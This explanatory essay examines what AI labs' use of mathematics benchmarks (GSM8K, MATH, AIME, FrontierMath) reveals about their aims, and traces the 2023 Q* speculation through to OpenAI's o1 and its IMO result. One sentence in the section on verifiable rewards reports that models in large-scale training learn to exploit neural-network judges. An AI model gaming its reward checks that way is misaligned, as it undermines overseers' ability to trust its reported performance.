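# What AI labs' choice of benchmark tasks, such as mathematics problems, reveals about the capabilities they are developing

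## What is being inferred when someone reads a capability from a benchmark?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing AI models. AI labs are companies that build large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text of their own. The labs run their models on dozens of benchmarks and publish some of the scores at each release. Mathematics problems have long been prominent among these tasks. Outsiders rarely see the work inside the labs, so they treat the choice of benchmarks and the scores as evidence of what a lab is building.

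In its simplest form the argument runs like this. A lab tests its model on mathematics. Mathematics takes reasoning, and often planning, which means choosing a sequence of steps towards a goal before carrying them out, and revising it when it fails. Therefore the lab is developing a model that can reason or plan. Many people argued this way in 2023, after reports that an OpenAI system called Q* could solve grade-school mathematics. The argument looks like one step, but it contains three claims:

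- Aims: the lab is working on reasoning or planning, and picked the test for that reason.
- Wider ability: the model can do more than the test, and would also do well on other tasks that call for reasoning or planning.
- Process: the model gets its answers by reasoning or planning, and not by some other route such as recalling a solution from its training data.

Suppose a lab reports that its model solves 95% of a set of school word problems. A reader might infer that the lab wants a model that plans, that the model can handle other tasks that seem to need planning, or that it solves the word problems by planning. Any one of these claims could be true and the other two false, with the same score. Only the first is true if the lab wants a model that plans and uses word problems because they are easy to mark, but the model met most of them in training and repeats the answers. Only the second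 is true if the lab just wanted a better chatbot, and the model also copes well with bookkeeping and travel timetables, but it does so by applying whatever routine the wording calls up, one step at a time, without laying out the steps in advance. Only the third is true if the lab wanted a homework helper to sell, and the model plans its steps for each word problem and revises the plan when a step fails, but can't do this for anything else.

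People usually use "capability" to mean an ability that shows across many tasks, including tasks outside the benchmark. No single score can establish a capability in that sense. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), a paper on using test failures to choose training data, likewise defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. It warns against diagnosing a weakness from one failed item, since the wording may have been ambiguous or the marking program may have misread the answer.

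Combined scores from many tests are better evidence, but they can still mislead. The research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into a single index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave tasks from Epoch's own work to six models, including the two at the top of the index. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. A lead in mathematics also does not guarantee a lead in other areas. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first on Epoch's mathematics index, with a record 170, but scored 164 on the software index, behind a model from Anthropic that scored 167.

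### Four mathematics tests

OpenAI made the best-known test of school arithmetic, GSM8K. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) describe it as 8,500 word problems written by people, with 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic to solve and has a number as its answer.

In one of their examples, Mrs. Lim milks her cows twice a day. Yesterday she got 68 gallons in the morning and 82 in the evening, and this morning she got 18 gallons fewer than yesterday morning. She has sold some of the milk at $3.50 a gallon and has 24 gallons left, and the task is to find how much she earned. This morning's milk comes to 68 − 18 = 50 gallons, and the three milkings together to 68 + 82 + 50 = 200. She sold 200 − 24 = 176 gallons, and 176 × 3.50 makes $616. What little difficulty there is lies in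 reading the problem correctly, since a solver has to subtract the 18 from the morning's figure and recognize that the 24 gallons are unsold. A solver can take the sentences nearly in order and calculate along the way, which is already a reason to be cautious about inferring planning from a good score.

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced the MATH benchmark, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. The model puts its final answer, a number or an expression, in a marked box, and a program checks whether it matches the correct one. In 2021, the best model got 6.9%. On a sample of 20 problems, a student who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist of the International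 Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

AI researchers test language models with the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which was written for people. According to its organiser, the Mathematical Association of America, the exam is for students who excelled in easier contests and gives them three hours to answer 15 questions, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer. *AIME 2026*, a version for language models, combines that year's two exams into 30 problems and marks each answer by whether the number matches the correct one. Each problem is therefore worth more than three percentage points of the score.

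A problem from the 2025 AIME, which Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* discusses at some length, gives the flavour. Take the parabola y = x² − 4 and rotate it 60° anticlockwise about the origin. Where do the old curve and the new one cross in the lower right quarter of the plane? Unlike Mrs. Lim's milk, this does not come with its order of operations, and the solver has to find a method. One way is to write out the equation of the rotated curve, substitute y = x² − 4 into it, and solve what results:

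3x⁴ + 2√3x³ − 25x² − 6√3x + 40 = 0

A shorter solution uses the parabola's symmetry about the vertical axis, which means that rotating it by 60° gives the same curve as reflecting it in the line y = −√3x. Reflection leaves points on that line fixed, so the crossing is where the line meets the original parabola. This gives x² + √3x − 4 = 0, a quadratic that any student at this level can solve, with positive root x = (√19 − √3)/2. Epoch AI found that the language models of the time worked through the long calculation, while clever humans could spot the reflection. Both methods give the same answer, so they earn the same mark.

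FrontierMath is much harder. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Olsson, 2024) announced the benchmark on behalf of Epoch AI, with hundreds of unpublished problems by more than 60 mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. The answer is a large number or a more complex mathematical object, which a program can check and which a model should have less than a 1% chance of guessing. After a revision in June 2026 that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, the benchmark has 338 problems, including 43 exceptionally difficult ones in a separate Tier 4 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*). The 2024 announcement had estimated that about one problem in 20 contained an error, so comparing scores across the two versions requires care.

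When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, no model it tried solved more than 2% of the problems, while the top models already scored above 90% on GSM8K and MATH. Those two tests were close to saturation, the point at which the best models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure saturation by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the statistical noise expected in that gap. They call a benchmark saturated when the leading models are indistinguishable and also near the highest score anyone has reached. By this measure, nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks are saturated.

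Labs use "saturate" loosely. OpenAI says on its launch page for *GPT-6 Astra* that the model saturates Tier 4 of FrontierMath, with a score of 97.6%. The other models in the same table score between 73.2% and 87.8%, so "saturates" can only mean that one model solves nearly all the problems. Akhtar and colleagues note in a footnote that saturating a benchmark counts as solving the task only if the benchmark was valid to begin with.

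### The answer and the working

All four tests score only the final answer, not how the model reached it. Hendrycks and colleagues nonetheless say that MATH measures "problem-solving ability", by which they mean analysing a problem, picking good heuristics out of many and chaining them together. That is a claim about process, and a program that checks only the boxed answer cannot verify it. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) repeat a common criticism of such tests, that a model can learn to produce correct answers without genuinely solving the problems.

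It might seem that one could just read the working. Before its final answer a model usually writes intermediate text, its chain of thought, and this text can make a great difference to the result. Cobbe and colleagues trained a fairly small model on GSM8K in two ways. When it wrote out the steps first, it solved 20.6% of the test problems, and when it had to give the answer at once, it solved 5.2%. (The benefit was not universal in 2021. On the harder MATH problems, Hendrycks and colleagues found that models did worse if they wrote out a solution first.)

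But written reasoning can help a model reach the right answer without being sound. Cobbe and colleagues note that some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning, and a rule that scores only the final answer counts them as correct. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) complains more broadly that researchers have models write out their reasoning mostly to improve the answers, and seldom evaluate the reasoning itself. The paper says it is "not obvious" how far even the hardest of these datasets test mathematical reasoning.

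A benchmark's instructions can also make planning harder to infer. Epoch AI's standard instructions for FrontierMath strongly recommend that the model begin with a high-level plan, summarise its findings from time to time and revise the plan if needed, which is very nearly the definition of planning given above. A model that follows this advice may well be planning, but a plan at the top of its transcript is poor evidence that it would have made one unprompted, or that the plan governed its later steps.

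### Who runs the test

How strongly a score supports each of the three claims depends a good deal on who ran the test and who chose to publish the result.

Labs run many tests that they never disclose. Benchmarks are cheap and quick enough for developers to run regularly during a model's development, as Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues note in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), and the results serve as frequent signals of its progress. These internal tests are probably the best evidence of a lab's aims, because its engineers use them to guide their work, but they are also the hardest for an outsider to obtain.

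Labs choose which test results to publish, and they often combine tests from different sources. OpenAI's tables for GPT-6 Astra include FrontierMath and other public benchmarks, internal tests with names such as "Internal Data Science Tasks", and an index compiled by an outside firm, Artificial Analysis. Anyone with access to a model can run it on MATH and compare the result with the lab's score. Readers have to trust the lab's score on a test whose tasks it keeps private, but its decision to build and advertise that test is some evidence of its priorities.

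Outsiders also run tests. Dekoninck and colleagues, at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, maintain MathArena. They have retired its competition benchmarks because models became too good at them, and now draw new questions from recent research papers. They publish the questions and the models' answers along with the scores. Epoch AI went further when it tested the Google system described in *AI co-mathematician* (2026). Its staff entered the problems from FrontierMath's Tier 4 and collected the answers themselves, so the developers never saw either. The system solved 23 of 48. Blind testing rules out one kind of favouritism, but it does not make the score comparable with every other score, because the system used its own tools and had no limit on computation, whereas Epoch AI's standard procedure cuts a model off after a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

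Outside testers are not always independent of the labs either. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the FrontierMath problems, and according to Besiroglu and colleagues, it has access to all 300 problem statements and all but 50 of the solutions. The lab xAI paid for Epoch AI's study of its Grok 4 model, though Epoch kept editorial control and called some of xAI's own performance charts misleading.

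Even when the model and the test stay the same, the result can depend on the harness, the software that presents the tasks to the model and passes back its replies. In ARC-AGI-3, a model has to find its way through unfamiliar environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recorded 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with the standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes. OpenAI put the higher figure in its announcement. It says in a footnote that its harness changes two settings to match real use more closely, and that the changes do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. That may be true, and the higher score may be the fairer picture of what customers get, but a reader who saw only the headline would not know that the lower score existed.

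## What did people infer from Q*'s grade-school mathematics, and were they right?

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned four days later. The day after his return, two news organisations reported that OpenAI had made a technical breakthrough. According to The Information, the breakthrough had enabled senior researchers to build a model called Q* (pronounced "Q star") that could solve mathematics problems it hadn't seen before. The article also described an older OpenAI project, GPT-Zero, whose members thought language models might make academic breakthroughs if given more time and computing power to answer questions.

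The detail about grade-school mathematics came from Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023). An anonymous source told Reuters that Q*, given vast computing resources, could solve certain problems at the level of grade-school students, and that this had made researchers very optimistic. Some at OpenAI thought Q* could be a breakthrough in the search for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as autonomous systems that surpass humans at most economically valuable work. Two sources also said that several researchers had written to the board to warn of a discovery that could threaten humanity.

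Reuters could not see the letter or verify what Q* could do, and the staff who wrote the letter did not reply. In one version of the Reuters story, a senior executive, Mira Murati, had told employees that the letter led to the board's actions. An OpenAI spokesperson rejected that account in a statement that appears in The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* (2023). According to APH Networks' *Contrary to reports, OpenAI probably isn't building humanity-threatening AI*, a source also suggested to The Verge that the board never received such a letter.

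Outsiders therefore had only a name, the school level of the mathematics, a claim about unseen problems and a hint that the system used a lot of computing power. They did not know the score or which test OpenAI had used, and they knew almost nothing about the method.

### Reading the task

Some people based their inferences mainly on the mathematics. In MIT Technology Review's newsletter The Algorithm, Heikkilä (2023) asked researchers how much such a breakthrough would matter. Wenda Li of the University of Edinburgh called mathematics a benchmark for reasoning. Li thought a machine that could reason about mathematics could in theory learn other tasks that build on existing information, such as writing code or drawing conclusions from a news article. Katie Collins of the University of Cambridge said that many mathematics problems require some multi-step planning. The Conversation's *Why OpenAI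 developing an artificial intelligence that's good at maths* argued that solving unseen problems might well be a significant breakthrough, since language models had so far struggled to emulate mathematical reasoning.

Collins's remark is easy to read too much into, because it concerned mathematics problems in general, while the news reports concerned grade-school ones. In the longer version of the article, The Algorithm's *AGI hype* (2023), Collins stressed that elementary-school problems are very different from the work of a top mathematician. Collins added that some models fail on simple problems but excel at hard ones. If so, the school level of the problems a model solves is a poor guide to what else it can do.

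In Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q\* project*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argued that a solver can work straight through the problems in GSM8K and MATH, but that other problems require search. He asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to seat 15 wedding guests at five tables of three, when several guests refused to sit with certain others. It filled three tables sensibly and then got stuck, because only two tables were left for three guests who all refused to sit with one another.

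No single step in GPT-4's answer was a mistake, but the early choices ruled out a solution, so a solver has to undo some of them and try again. Revising a failed sequence of steps is half of planning, and ordinary word problems rarely require it. If the leak had been that Q* could solve seating puzzles, the inference to planning would have been much stronger. The inference from grade-school mathematics was weak, and the people who came closest to the truth relied mostly on other evidence.

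### Reading OpenAI's papers

OpenAI had already published two papers on teaching language models to solve such problems. One was the 2021 paper in which Cobbe and colleagues introduced GSM8K. Its main proposal was to pair the model that writes solutions, the generator, with a second model that checks them, the verifier. The method has four steps:

1. Train the generator on worked solutions, so that it can write out solutions of its own.
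2. Have it write many solutions to the training problems, and let a program mark each one right or wrong by its final number.
3. Train the verifier on these marked solutions, so that it learns to estimate how likely a solution is to be right.
4. For a new problem, have the generator write 100 solutions and return the one that the verifier rates highest.

A small generator with a small verifier did about as well as a generator 30 times as large on its own, so recognising a good solution can be easier than producing one. The method is also an early case of improving answers through test-time compute, which is computation spent while a model answers rather than while it is trained.

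The verifier still learned from final answers, so it also learned from solutions that were right by luck. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (May 2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI turned to MATH, a harder benchmark, and trained a verifier to grade every step. Researchers call this a process reward model, whereas an outcome reward model gives the whole solution one score.

One simple way to combine the grades is to multiply them. If the verifier gives each step of a three-step solution a 0.9 chance of being correct, the solution scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. If the last step gets only 0.2, the score falls to about 0.16, and the low grade also shows where the error probably is. Lightman and colleagues found that step-by-step grading produced better results than grading only at the end. But it was expensive, because no program could reliably check the steps and OpenAI had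 to pay people to grade 800,000 of them across 75,000 solutions.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert drew on both papers in *The Q\*, hypothesis* (Lambert, 2023), a guess he published two days after the news broke. He also drew on Tree of Thoughts, a method that researchers at Princeton and Google DeepMind had published in May 2023. A model using this method writes several possible next steps, continues from the promising ones and abandons the others, whereas in ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning it writes one line of steps. Lambert proposed that OpenAI was generating these branching trees of steps, scoring each step with a process reward model, and then training the language model on the scored steps by offline reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it for good results, and the offline kind uses a stored collection of attempts.

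This hypothesis accounted for the "vast computing resources" in the Reuters story. Lambert suggested that OpenAI had replaced the human graders with AI models, which would have to score an enormous number of steps. He thought Q* was a much smaller leap than people believed. Others, including Jim Fan of the chipmaker Nvidia, made similar guesses. Fan's version also combined a language model with tree search and process reward models, according to The Decoder.

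Timothy Lee reached a similar conclusion by comparing OpenAI's work with AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the top Go player Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo had one neural network to propose moves and another to judge positions, and used them to explore thousands of possible continuations before each move. OpenAI's generator resembled the first network and its verifier the second. Adding a tree of possible steps would produce a system much like AlphaGo that works on language. Timothy Lee's educated guess was that Q* was an effort to combine language models with this kind of search, and ideally to train the combination by reinforcement learning.

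He also saw two obstacles. The first was checking whether reasoning is correct. AlphaGo could play against itself because the rules of Go settle who won, but in May 2023 OpenAI was still paying people to check reasoning. The second, which seemed to him more fundamental, was learning while working on a problem. A person at a whiteboard learns from each failed attempt, but AlphaGo's networks did not change during a game. He suspected that a truly general reasoner would need a new architecture.

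### Reading a hire and a name

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, posted that Q* was probably "OpenAI attempts at planning", and that the company had pretty much hired Noam Brown to work on that. Brown had recently been LeCun's colleague at Meta, where he worked on an AI for Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. Before that, he had built the first AI to play poker at a superhuman level.

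According to Understanding AI, when Brown joined OpenAI in June 2023, five months before the leak, he publicly announced that he would investigate how to make the methods behind his game-playing programs "truly general". He conceded that answers might be 1,000 times slower and more costly, and asked what people would be willing to pay for a new cancer drug. This statement of his aims describes test-time compute fairly exactly.

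The name was a much weaker clue, though it attracted plenty of attention. In reinforcement learning, Q(s, a) stands for the total reward that a program can expect if it takes action a in situation s. An asterisk conventionally marks the best achievable version, which satisfies this equation when each action has a predictable result:

Q*(s, a) = r + γ · max Q*(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation that follows, γ is a discount on later rewards, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available next. The star also appears in A* (pronounced "A star"), a well-known search method that finds a short route through a network by always extending the path with the smallest sum of distance so far and estimated distance remaining. Lambert at first guessed that Q* was some merger of the two, and called this a tin hat theory. The guess didn't specify what the program would search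 over, and he needed the papers to fill that in. Timothy Lee traced the Q to DeepMind's programs for Atari games and Go, both of which used a Q function.

Such inferences can be wrong, as the project's next code name shows. OpenAI later called it Strawberry, and many people connected the name with counting the r's in "strawberry", a popular test that language models kept failing. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown called this a complete coincidence. As far as Lightman could tell, someone in the room had been eating strawberries when the project needed a name.

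### The sceptics

LeCun was also one of the sceptics. According to APH Networks, he and other researchers doubted that Q* was more than an extension of existing work at OpenAI and elsewhere, though such an extension could still be an attempt at planning. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Board Didn't Receive A Letter About Q\** reports that Lambert told TechCrunch Q* was probably related to methods mostly for studying high-school mathematics problems. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University and a frequent critic of the labs, replied sarcastically to a screenshot of output from Microsoft's Bing, which ran on OpenAI's technology, stating that Australia does not exist. He wrote that he was glad OpenAI had had that breakthrough, according to The Information.

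Li, whose doubts were more technical, thought the field lacked the algorithms, and perhaps even the right architectures, to solve mathematics problems reliably, because recognising patterns was probably not enough.

### From MathGen to o1

Altman revealed little in the months that followed. Futurism's *Star F\*ckers* quotes him as saying "we haven't cracked the code yet". In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers.

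The fullest account of how Q* led to o1 is TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you*, from August 2025, which draws on interviews with people who built it. Lightman joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on MathGen, a team teaching models to solve high-school competition problems. In 2023 the company made the breakthrough that it first called Q* and then Strawberry. The method combined language models, reinforcement learning and test-time compute, which gave a model extra time to plan, work through a problem and check its steps. OpenAI then set up a team under Daniel Selsam to extend the work, and that team became part of the larger project that produced o1.

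TechCrunch's account is second-hand on some technical points. For instance, it credits OpenAI with introducing chain of thought, although Google researchers had published the technique in January 2022. But its main account of how the work developed fits what was known in 2023. The original Reuters story had mentioned a group, formed from earlier "Code Gen" and "Math Gen" teams, that was trying to improve the reasoning of existing models. This was a better clue to what OpenAI was doing than the grade-school tests. MathGen also continued after Q*, and one of its members described to Scientific American how the team prepared a model for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

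The people who built o1 judged it by how it reasoned as well as by its mathematics scores. Lightman told Sequoia Capital that he became convinced when a newly trained model beat all the team's earlier systems on the mathematics tests and he then read its chains of thought. When the model got stuck, it wrote that something was wrong, backtracked and tried another approach. Lightman had doubted that he would ever see this from a program that only predicts the next token. Brown said that the team had discussed at length how to produce such backtracking and had tried letting the model think for longer, at least as a baseline, and that the ability then emerged almost by itself. Outsiders in 2023 had neither scores nor chains of thought to examine.

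### Does o1 search a tree?

Lambert, Timothy Lee and Fan had all predicted some form of tree search, so it matters whether o1 contains it. In an explicit tree search, a program keeps track of several unfinished solutions, scores them and chooses which to extend. A model can do something similar without such a program by producing one long text in which it writes that an approach has failed and starts on another.

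OpenAI's own descriptions of o1 are consistent with the model writing a single text. The launch announcement, quoted in Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, attributes o1's abilities to reinforcement learning, through which it learns to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try a different approach when the current one fails. leehanchung (2024) reports that an OpenAI researcher confirmed in a Twitter Q&A that o1 is a single model and not a system of several parts. In the podcast, Brown said that AlphaGo's form of tree search worked for Go but not for poker, and that o1's way of thinking for longer is much more general.

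None of these statements explicitly rules out tree search in o1. The "single model" remark comes close to ruling it out when o1 answers a question, because a tree search with a separate verifier would be a system of several parts. But OpenAI could still have used tree search during training to produce examples for the model to learn from. Most outside analysts have settled on the simpler explanation. *o1 a technical primer* argues that o1 uses no explicit search algorithm, and that reinforcement learning made it better at searching implicitly through its chain of thought. *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, presents the argument that all of o1's "search" takes place within reinforcement learning, with no tree and no grading of individual steps.

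The method OpenAI used in 2023 may have differed from o1's. Shortly after o1 came out, Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* still maintained that Q* had begun as some kind of search over a tree of reasoning. If so, Lambert was right about Q* but wrong about what OpenAI eventually released. Nothing OpenAI has said about o1 rules this out.

### Which guesses held up

| Guess | Main evidence | Result |
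|---|---|---|
| LeCun: an attempt at planning | The hiring of Noam Brown | Right about the aim, silent on the method |
| Lambert: tree search, step-level grading and offline reinforcement learning | Published papers, and the report of heavy computing | Right about reinforcement learning on reasoning; the tree is unlikely in o1 and the step-level grading unconfirmed |
| Timothy Lee: AlphaGo-style search joined to a language model | Published papers, the hiring of Brown, and the name | Right about reinforcement learning and longer thinking; the search took a simpler form |
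| Q-learning joined to A* | The name | No support in TechCrunch's account |
| Sceptics: an extension of existing work | Earlier research | Right about the ingredients, wrong if they meant that little would come of it |

Timothy Lee considered the method that worked, but rejected it. In discussing the wedding puzzle, he observed that GPT-4 could backtrack by adding more text to its context window, the text a model can take into account. He thought this would not scale well, and preferred to give the model a "backspace key" and a record of the combinations it had tried. o1 backtracks by adding more text, and its failed attempts stay in the context window while it works on the next one. This also partly addresses Lee's worry about learning from failure, without the new architecture that he and Li thought might be necessary.

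The sceptics had a good point that none of the techniques was new on its own. TechCrunch agrees, and says OpenAI's contribution was to combine them. But it was a mistake to conclude that the work was therefore unimportant, because reasoning models later became the core technology of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer. The most alarming reading was that Q* was itself a discovery that could threaten humanity. That reading depended on a letter no reporter had seen, and nothing in the later accounts of Q* supports it.

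If the reports had said only that OpenAI had made a breakthrough called Q*, without mentioning mathematics, LeCun could have made the same guess, because he based it on whom the company had hired. People could also have guessed test-time compute from Brown's announcement and from The Information's description of GPT-Zero. The mathematics mattered more to Lambert and Timothy Lee, because it led them to the right papers, where they could read about the methods. Lambert noted that researchers had evaluated both Tree of Thoughts and process reward models on reasoning problems like the ones in the news.

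Without the papers and the hire, people could say from the mathematics only that the model might reason, that reasoning might be useful elsewhere, and that many mathematics problems involve planning. These claims were sensible, but they would have applied equally to a verifier that picks the best of 100 attempts and a model that learns to correct itself, which are very different systems.

OpenAI had also tested much narrower systems on mathematics. Lightman told Sequoia Capital that his team had built various bespoke systems for mathematics before o1's method overtook them, and Brown said that a lot of the research leading up to o1 did not pan out. In 2021, OpenAI was using grade-school mathematics to test the generator and verifier of Cobbe and colleagues, which solved word problems. Someone who heard only that OpenAI was testing a new system on grade-school mathematics could have concluded,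 as people did in 2023, that a general planner was on its way.

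## Why do AI labs choose mathematics problems?

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, to diagnose language models' reasoning failures and help researchers reduce them. They wrote that models already matched people on many tasks but still struggled with problems that take several steps, so mathematical reasoning "reveals a critical weakness in modern language models". A model wrote its solution one word at a time and had no way to correct itself, so a single mistake could ruin the whole solution.

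"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems", a 2021 OpenAI paper, introduced GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math problems. OpenAI's researchers could have used MATH, which Hendrycks and colleagues had published seven months earlier, but they thought it was so hard that progress on it would be difficult to measure. So they had people write easier problems in a "difficulty sweet spot", where the largest models did badly but not hopelessly.

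Hendrycks and colleagues, who worked at universities, had called mathematics "a valuable testbed" for problem-solving and pointed out that it is used throughout the sciences. They also stressed that larger models, which were solving most other text-based tasks almost automatically, barely improved on MATH. If the trend continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach 40% accuracy.

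Both groups chose mathematics largely because models were bad at it. That would be a good reason for almost any lab, whether or not it was interested in planning, and mathematics has other advantages that apply just as broadly.

### Answers that a program can check

Mathematics problems with a single answer are cheap to mark. This has always helped with testing, and it now matters at least as much for training, because of a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The method rewards a model when an automatic check finds its answer correct. *Tulu 3* (2024), a detailed account of the training of a family of open models, introduced the name, though researchers had already used the idea to improve mathematical skill alone. It works like this:

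1. Collect problems with known answers. The Tülu team used the training problems of GSM8K and MATH, about 15,000 in all, and as many instructions that a program can check for compliance.
2. Have the model write a solution to each problem, with the final answer in a form that a program can find.
3. Let the program compare this answer with the correct one. In Tülu 3 a match earned 10 points and anything else earned nothing.
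4. Adjust the model so that it becomes more likely to write the solutions that earned a reward. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the model it was at the start.
5. Repeat with more problems, many thousands of times.

The Chinese lab DeepSeek describes a version of this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its model R1-Zero wrote 16 solutions to every question, and the training algorithm compared each solution with the rest of its group:

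A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here r is the reward for one solution, and A, its "advantage", sets how strongly the training encourages or discourages that solution. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 solutions are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all 16 are wrong, no solution scores above the average and the model learns nothing from the question. A lab therefore needs problems that its model solves only some of the time. Tülu 3 showed a similar limit with a different algorithm. The smallest model rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, but a larger one stayed at 93.5%, probably because it had little left to gain.

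DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without teaching it how to reason. It rewarded the model only for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places. During training, the model's solutions grew longer, it began to check its work and try alternatives, and its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A program had to mark more than five million solutions, 512 in each of 10,400 training steps. By comparison, people had graded 800,000 individual solution steps for OpenAI by 2023. DeepSeek decided against using a neural network as the judge for these tasks because models in large-scale training learn to exploit such judges.

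A lab can want mathematics problems without caring about mathematics. DeepSeek's stated aim was general reasoning, and the Tülu team wanted an all-round assistant. A lab that wants to build a planner or a coding assistant, or to test a new training algorithm, also needs thousands of problems with answers that a program can check. Researchers who study the training method itself tend to use mathematics too. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) evaluates models on seven benchmarks that are common in such work, including three years of the AIME, a set of 500 problems from MATH, and a tournament run by Harvard and MIT students.

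The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. It helps if everyone agrees on what a good solution is, and if checks take seconds, rarely misjudge quality and can run on many solutions at once. He says virtually every popular benchmark of the past ten years has these properties. Competition problems have them because they come with an answer key, without which checking an answer can take as long as solving the problem. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), also considers verifiability the best predictor of what AI will learn to do well, because it determines how far a model can practise.

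Code is also easy to check, since a computer can run it against prepared tests, and DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on programming problems as well as mathematics. Ease of checking therefore explains why labs choose mathematics over poetry, but not why they so often choose it over code.

### Known difficulty and new problems every year

Mathematics competitions provide a rough scale of difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues took their five difficulty levels from a website for competition students. The website often rates the first few problems of a contest for younger pupils as level 1, and it rates AIME problems as level 5. Epoch AI rates AIME problems between 2 and 6 on a scale from 1 (an easy word problem) to 10 (the hardest problem in any high-school competition).

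Alexander Wei of OpenAI compares tests by how long the best humans need to solve one problem. In the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, he puts this at about 0.1 minutes for GSM8K, 1 minute for MATH, 10 minutes for the AIME and 100 minutes for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. The last two estimates are close to the average time the exams allow per problem, 12 minutes for the AIME and 90 for the IMO.

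These tests don't quite form a single scale, despite the neat factor of ten. The first three require an answer, while the IMO requires a proof. The time a problem takes people is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model. On Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alexander Wei said that models were better at problems made up of many small steps than at those that need a leap of insight, as problems in combinatorics often do. Still, when a model outgrows one test, the lab knows roughly which kind to use next.

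Mathematics competitions also supply new problems every year. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) bases its benchmark on these contests. The AIME and the Harvard–MIT tournament each provide 30 problems in February, followed by the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) in March, the IMO in July, and the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, in December. The organisers check that their problems are original, and a model released before a contest can't have trained on them. The organisers have also already borne the expense of producing the problems, whereas Humanity's Last Exam, a private benchmark of expert questions in many subjects, needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributions.

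Competitions also provide human scores for comparison. On the 2025 AIME, Balunovic and colleagues report scores of 84.4% for the top 1% of human participants and 95.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5. Such results are also easy to understand, which is a less scientific reason for choosing mathematics.

### The 2025 Olympiad

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 out of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal. Like the contestants, it had two sessions of four and a half hours and no internet. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and three former medallists graded them. Its response to the sixth problem stated that it had no answer.

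Two of the three people on the OpenAI team explained their choice in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025). Alexander Wei called mathematics "a very good proving ground for AI", because people can agree more easily on whether a proof is correct than on whether a poem is good. The team wanted to tackle hard problems with general methods that they hoped would also work elsewhere. Sheryl Hsu added that OpenAI's goal was to build AGI, and not necessarily to write papers or win competitions.

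According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), Alexander Wei wrote that OpenAI's team had achieved its result "not via narrow, task-specific methodology" but through general-purpose reinforcement learning and more test-time compute. The model could reason for hours, whereas o1 had reasoned for seconds. Noam Brown, the third team member, told Sequoia Capital that it also did some of its work in parallel. Jerry Tworek, also of OpenAI, wrote that the model had received "very little IMO-specific work", and that the same reinforcement learning system was used for OpenAI's general agent and its entry in a programming contest.

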